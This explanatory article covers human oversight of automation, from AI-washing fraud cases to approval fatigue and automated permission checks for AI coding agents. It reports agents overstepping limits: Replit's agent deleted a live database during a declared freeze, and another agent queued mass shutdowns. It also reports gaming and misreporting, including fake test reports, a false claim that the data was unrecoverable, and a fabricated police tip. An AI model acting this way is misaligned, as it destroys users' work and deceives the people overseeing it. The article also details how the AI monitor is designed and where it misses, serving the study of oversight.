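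Remote control of 1X's home robot is closer to remote driving than to the advice that Waymo's staff give. Buyers know in advance that a person may control the robot, so they can judge whether it is worth the price. Each session can help train the software. Buyers still have to accept a stranger looking around their home through the robot's cameras, though 1X lets them put rooms off limits and blur people in the video. Nate's customers had no such choice if, as prosecutors allege, workers were secretly completing their purchases.

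### Old fraud law, new claims

American authorities have mostly dealt with false claims about automation under ordinary fraud law. The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases to Theranos, the blood-testing company that ran most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own device. In each case, the company credited its technology with results it was getting by other means. Fraud law forbids false or misleading statements about what the technology does, but not the use of hidden workers.

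Punishments have varied widely. In 2024 two investment advisers paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle SEC findings that they had advertised AI they did not have. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company that invented results for its AI fraud detector, went to prison for a year and a day. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts the criminal charges over Nate with a settlement a few months earlier, on similar facts, that involved only negligence and no fine, which matches Presto's settlement. The alleged concealment at Nate may explain part of the difference, but White & Case also sees prosecutors becoming more confident about AI cases.

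The SEC protects investors, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with claims made to customers. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI abilities. Many involved claims made to other businesses, so a restaurant chain buying a voice system has some protection too. The FTC has also pursued suppliers that gave resellers misleading sales material. States can also act on marketing, as California did over Tesla's product names.

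It is still uncertain which claims about AI break the law, because companies have usually settled without admitting wrongdoing. Quinn Emanuel describes Saniger's case as the first over such claims to head towards trial. A jury might have to decide whether a company that leaves the people doing the work out of its automation rate is lying or merely defining automation generously.

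## AI software agents: people who approve actions and repair the damage

The human fail-safe for an AI software agent is usually the user, whereas Nate allegedly hid the people who did its app's work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. Agents are most commonly used to write software, where a single wrong command can delete a company's records. The user may have to reject the command before it runs, interrupt the agent while it works, or restore the records afterwards.

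### How an agent works and where people come in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout page crashes. The model drafts a plan and requests a tool, such as a code search. The surrounding program runs the search and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The model might edit a file, run the tests and use the error messages to edit again. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished, reaches a limit or sends the user a question.

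| What the person does | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Before it runs | The agent waits |
| Watches and interrupts | While the agent works | The agent carries on |
| Reviews the finished work | Before the changes go live | The changes wait |
| Restores from a backup | After the damage | The damage remains |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its Claude models. About 73% of the actions seemed to involve a person in some way. That figure is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. People took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds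 of them.

### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, but the high rate could also be a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they were reading some of what it produced.

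To separate fatigue from good judgment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the commands to an automatic check, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. The breakdown below uses Anthropic's totals.

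| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

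Fatigue explains part of why testers missed dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even fresh testers missed five out of six, so asking them less often would not have been enough. Developers protecting their own code might do better than paid testers. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a new default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

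Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. About 62% had at some point skipped permission checks altogether or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

### Experienced users watch instead

Newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

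The interruptions are limited evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns may still have missed a dangerous action in the rest.

The longest agent turns also take more time to watch than they used to. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Bainbridge's sources, people can watch effectively for about half an hour.

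An agent can make the user's job easier by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The user is then on call, like Waymo's remote staff. This arrangement has the same weakness, because the agent asks only about problems it has detected. Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions are a good sign when the success rate rises, but the success rate doesn't measure how much damage the failures did.

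### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he was delighted for the first week. Then he found that the agent had been producing fake data and false test reports, which hid bugs.

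Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also told the agent to make no changes without his permission and to show him every proposal first. When its database queries came back empty, the agent ran a command anyway and deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

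The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, so he could not get the data back. In fact, Replit's rollback function worked, and he used it to recover the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent, however, had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's report. People repairing damage should never have to rely on the system that caused it for information about it.

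Lemkin's instructions said that nothing could happen without his approval, but they worked only as a request. The agent still had access to the live database, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of his app shared a single database. When he asked the agent why it had run the command, it answered that it had "panicked". A language model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text, so this one reveals little about the cause.

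The accounts differ on some details. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, while The Register links them to a different fault, the creation of fictional people in a database. heise reports that the app was a demonstration, though it held real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's current documentation says the separation is now standard, with the agent's sessions connecting to the development database and published apps using the live one. This protects live data much better than another warning to the agent would, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. SaaStr welcomed the changes but objected that the planning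 mode still would not enforce a true freeze.

### What a backup cannot undo

Lemkin's data was recoverable because all the damage was inside one database that Replit had copied. In many failures the damage spreads further. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to find what would have rescued each one. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have rescued 35. In 56 runs the fault was in a plan or a policy, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

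In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account's name back. The same problem is more serious with real services, where a restored agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

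A person watching would often have had time to intervene. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. However, an AI model annotated the runs, most of the tasks were research questions from public tests, and the sample contained no successful runs. Successful runs might also contain many ignored contradictions, in which case a person looking for them would face many false alarms.

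Backups also help only after someone notices the damage. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

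Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Here, the spam marking kept the impact small, because no one at Anthropic alerted the police early enough to stop an investigator who would have followed the tip. If an investigator had followed it in August, nothing done later could have recovered the time spent or spared a family false hope.

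Irreversible actions like this made up only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, but that is still about 8,000 in a million. They are the obvious ones for people to review, provided the software can recognise them beforehand.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument that oversight degrades the overseer with the workload. Users have to judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In interviews cited in the paper, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

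The second part applies Bainbridge's point about lost practice to developers who no longer write the code they review. Beginners may never acquire the judgment needed to review code. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. AI developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce poor work in the next model.

The evidence for the workload problem is fairly good, and the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits it. But that drop happened within a single session, so it shows tiredness or habit, which a break might cure, rather than lost skill. The case for lasting skill loss among people who supervise agents relies heavily on evidence from other fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results have many possible explanations. Gan and Gan cite an experiment in which AI help affected how well people learned a new programming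 library, but they do not treat it as a measure of long-term decline. They propose following reviewers over time and testing them repeatedly, which would settle more than the evidence either side has now.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend supporting the people in the loop rather than removing them. They want developers of agents to add pauses at well-chosen moments and displays that help a returning user catch up. They want employers to rotate the work, teach staff to recognise fatigue and protect time for practising the underlying skills. All of these measures take time, and people use agents to save time.

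### Letting another program approve

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to the automatic check, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's subscription plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Reading a file or editing one inside the project needs no check. Riskier actions go to a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence it. A quick first pass stops any doubtful action, and a slower second pass rechecks it to clear false alarms. If the check refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

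In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work has not agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

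The check has also prevented serious damage inside Anthropic. During one long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which the company's software runs. It had also queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from AI training jobs in progress. The check stopped these commands before they ran. Anthropic describes two other cases in which the check prevented damage, but these examples don't show how often it fails.

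A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 also appears to favour the automatic check. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, tested the check with deliberately constructed attacks, and improvements made during that work reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

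Automatic checking also gives a rough idea of how much manual approval reduces output. Business users who adopted it submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes offered for review. But the keenest users may have adopted it first, and more changes are not necessarily better ones. Somebody also has to review the extra pull requests, so some of the human work has shifted to code review.

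A check that sends only suspicious commands to a person could make human approvals more useful. If 100 of 100,000 commands were dangerous, a check that caught 89% of those and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest would flag 89 dangerous commands and about 400 harmless ones. The other 11 dangerous commands would run without review. Roughly one in every five or six commands the person reviewed would be dangerous, instead of one in every 1,000. Experiments on vigilance suggest that people do far better when there is regularly something to find.

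### Shared blind spots and high-stakes approvals

An AI that checks another AI may make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this. If one program writes flawed code at a certain rate and another checks it, then

flaws that escape = flaw rate × usual miss rate × coincidence ratio.

The usual miss rate is measured on flaws that someone else has planted. The ratio compares the checker's miss rate on the first program's own flaws with this usual rate, so it is above 1 if the checker is worse at finding the first program's flaws. For example, suppose 10% of changes contain a flaw and the checker misses 10% of planted flaws. If it also misses 10% of the first program's own flaws, the ratio is 1 and flaws escape in 1% of changes. If it misses 30% of them, the ratio is 3 and flaws escape in 3% of changes. Ghanem expects high ratios where both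 programs learned from similar data, but acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this across writing, defending and testing software together.

Claude Code uses a Claude model to check the agent's actions. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker removes one source of shared error, but the two models still have similar training. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs fail in different ways, so they are better checks for the faults they cover. Adding a person does not guarantee independence either, as the six catches out of 116 show. Reviewers are even less independent when they read the machine's verdict first, a problem also seen in doctors' automation bias.

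Ghanem would decide where people are needed by asking how serious an action's consequences are, whether it can be undone, how urgent it is, how easily a machine can verify it and whether an attacker might be interfering. By these criteria, deleting a live customer database should require a person's approval, because it is serious, hard to undo and rarely urgent. Disconnecting a server that is under attack may be better left to software, because it is urgent and someone can reconnect the server later. Ghanem also holds that only people should set a system's requirements, be accountable for it and have the power to halt it.

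Anthropic similarly advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but opposes laws that would require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that position, though its data on approvals support it. The data do not support the assumption that people will be careful once requests are rare. The fresh testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. A useful request would have to show the consequences, for instance that the command will erase 1,206 customer records from the live system, and perhaps make the user type the database's name before the command runs.

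### When the AI or its checker is unavailable

Agents usually run on another company's computers, so an outage or a lost connection can stop them even when their own software is working. A team building a new feature can write the code by hand or wait, but waiting is much harder if the team needs the agent to repair a website that is already down. Claude Code also shuts itself down when it is running unattended and the automatic check repeatedly refuses its actions, because there is nobody to ask.

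Unlike a shutdown, some failures are hard to notice. In one collection of failed runs that Wang and colleagues searched, the AI provider's content filter had cut off the lead agent in 26 of 58 cases. The surrounding program then delivered a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who saw only that answer would have had no reason to suspect an interruption. Checking tools can also fail without anyone noticing. Code may compile and go live even though the security scanner failed to analyse it.

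Once staff do notice, they have to find errors without the tool, and training that begins on the day of the outage comes too late. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve. Suppose that people lose 10% of their checking ability each period without practice, and new training takes effect only in the fourth. The reserve must survive three losses, so

starting skill = required skill ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 × required skill.

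The staff would need to be 37% better than the minimum on the day the checker failed. A quicker remedy is for reviewers to accept more false alarms. In the modelled organisation whose staff at first caught only 21.5% of errors, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work rather than 5% lets reviewers catch 50.6% without any extra skill. Work slows down because they reject more good changes, but that may be acceptable during a short outage.

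In the model, keeping staff skilled enough to catch at least half of all errors throughout any interruption raises that organisation's costs by about 15%. With less capable checkers, it adds no cost because staff already get enough practice. No one has measured this cost in a real software team.

Other industries make such practice compulsory. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the role. They also take a test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A software company could require a set number of code reviews without AI each quarter and plant known faults in some of the code. The planted faults would matter more than the number of reviews, because reviewers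 can approve a lot of code without getting better at finding faults.
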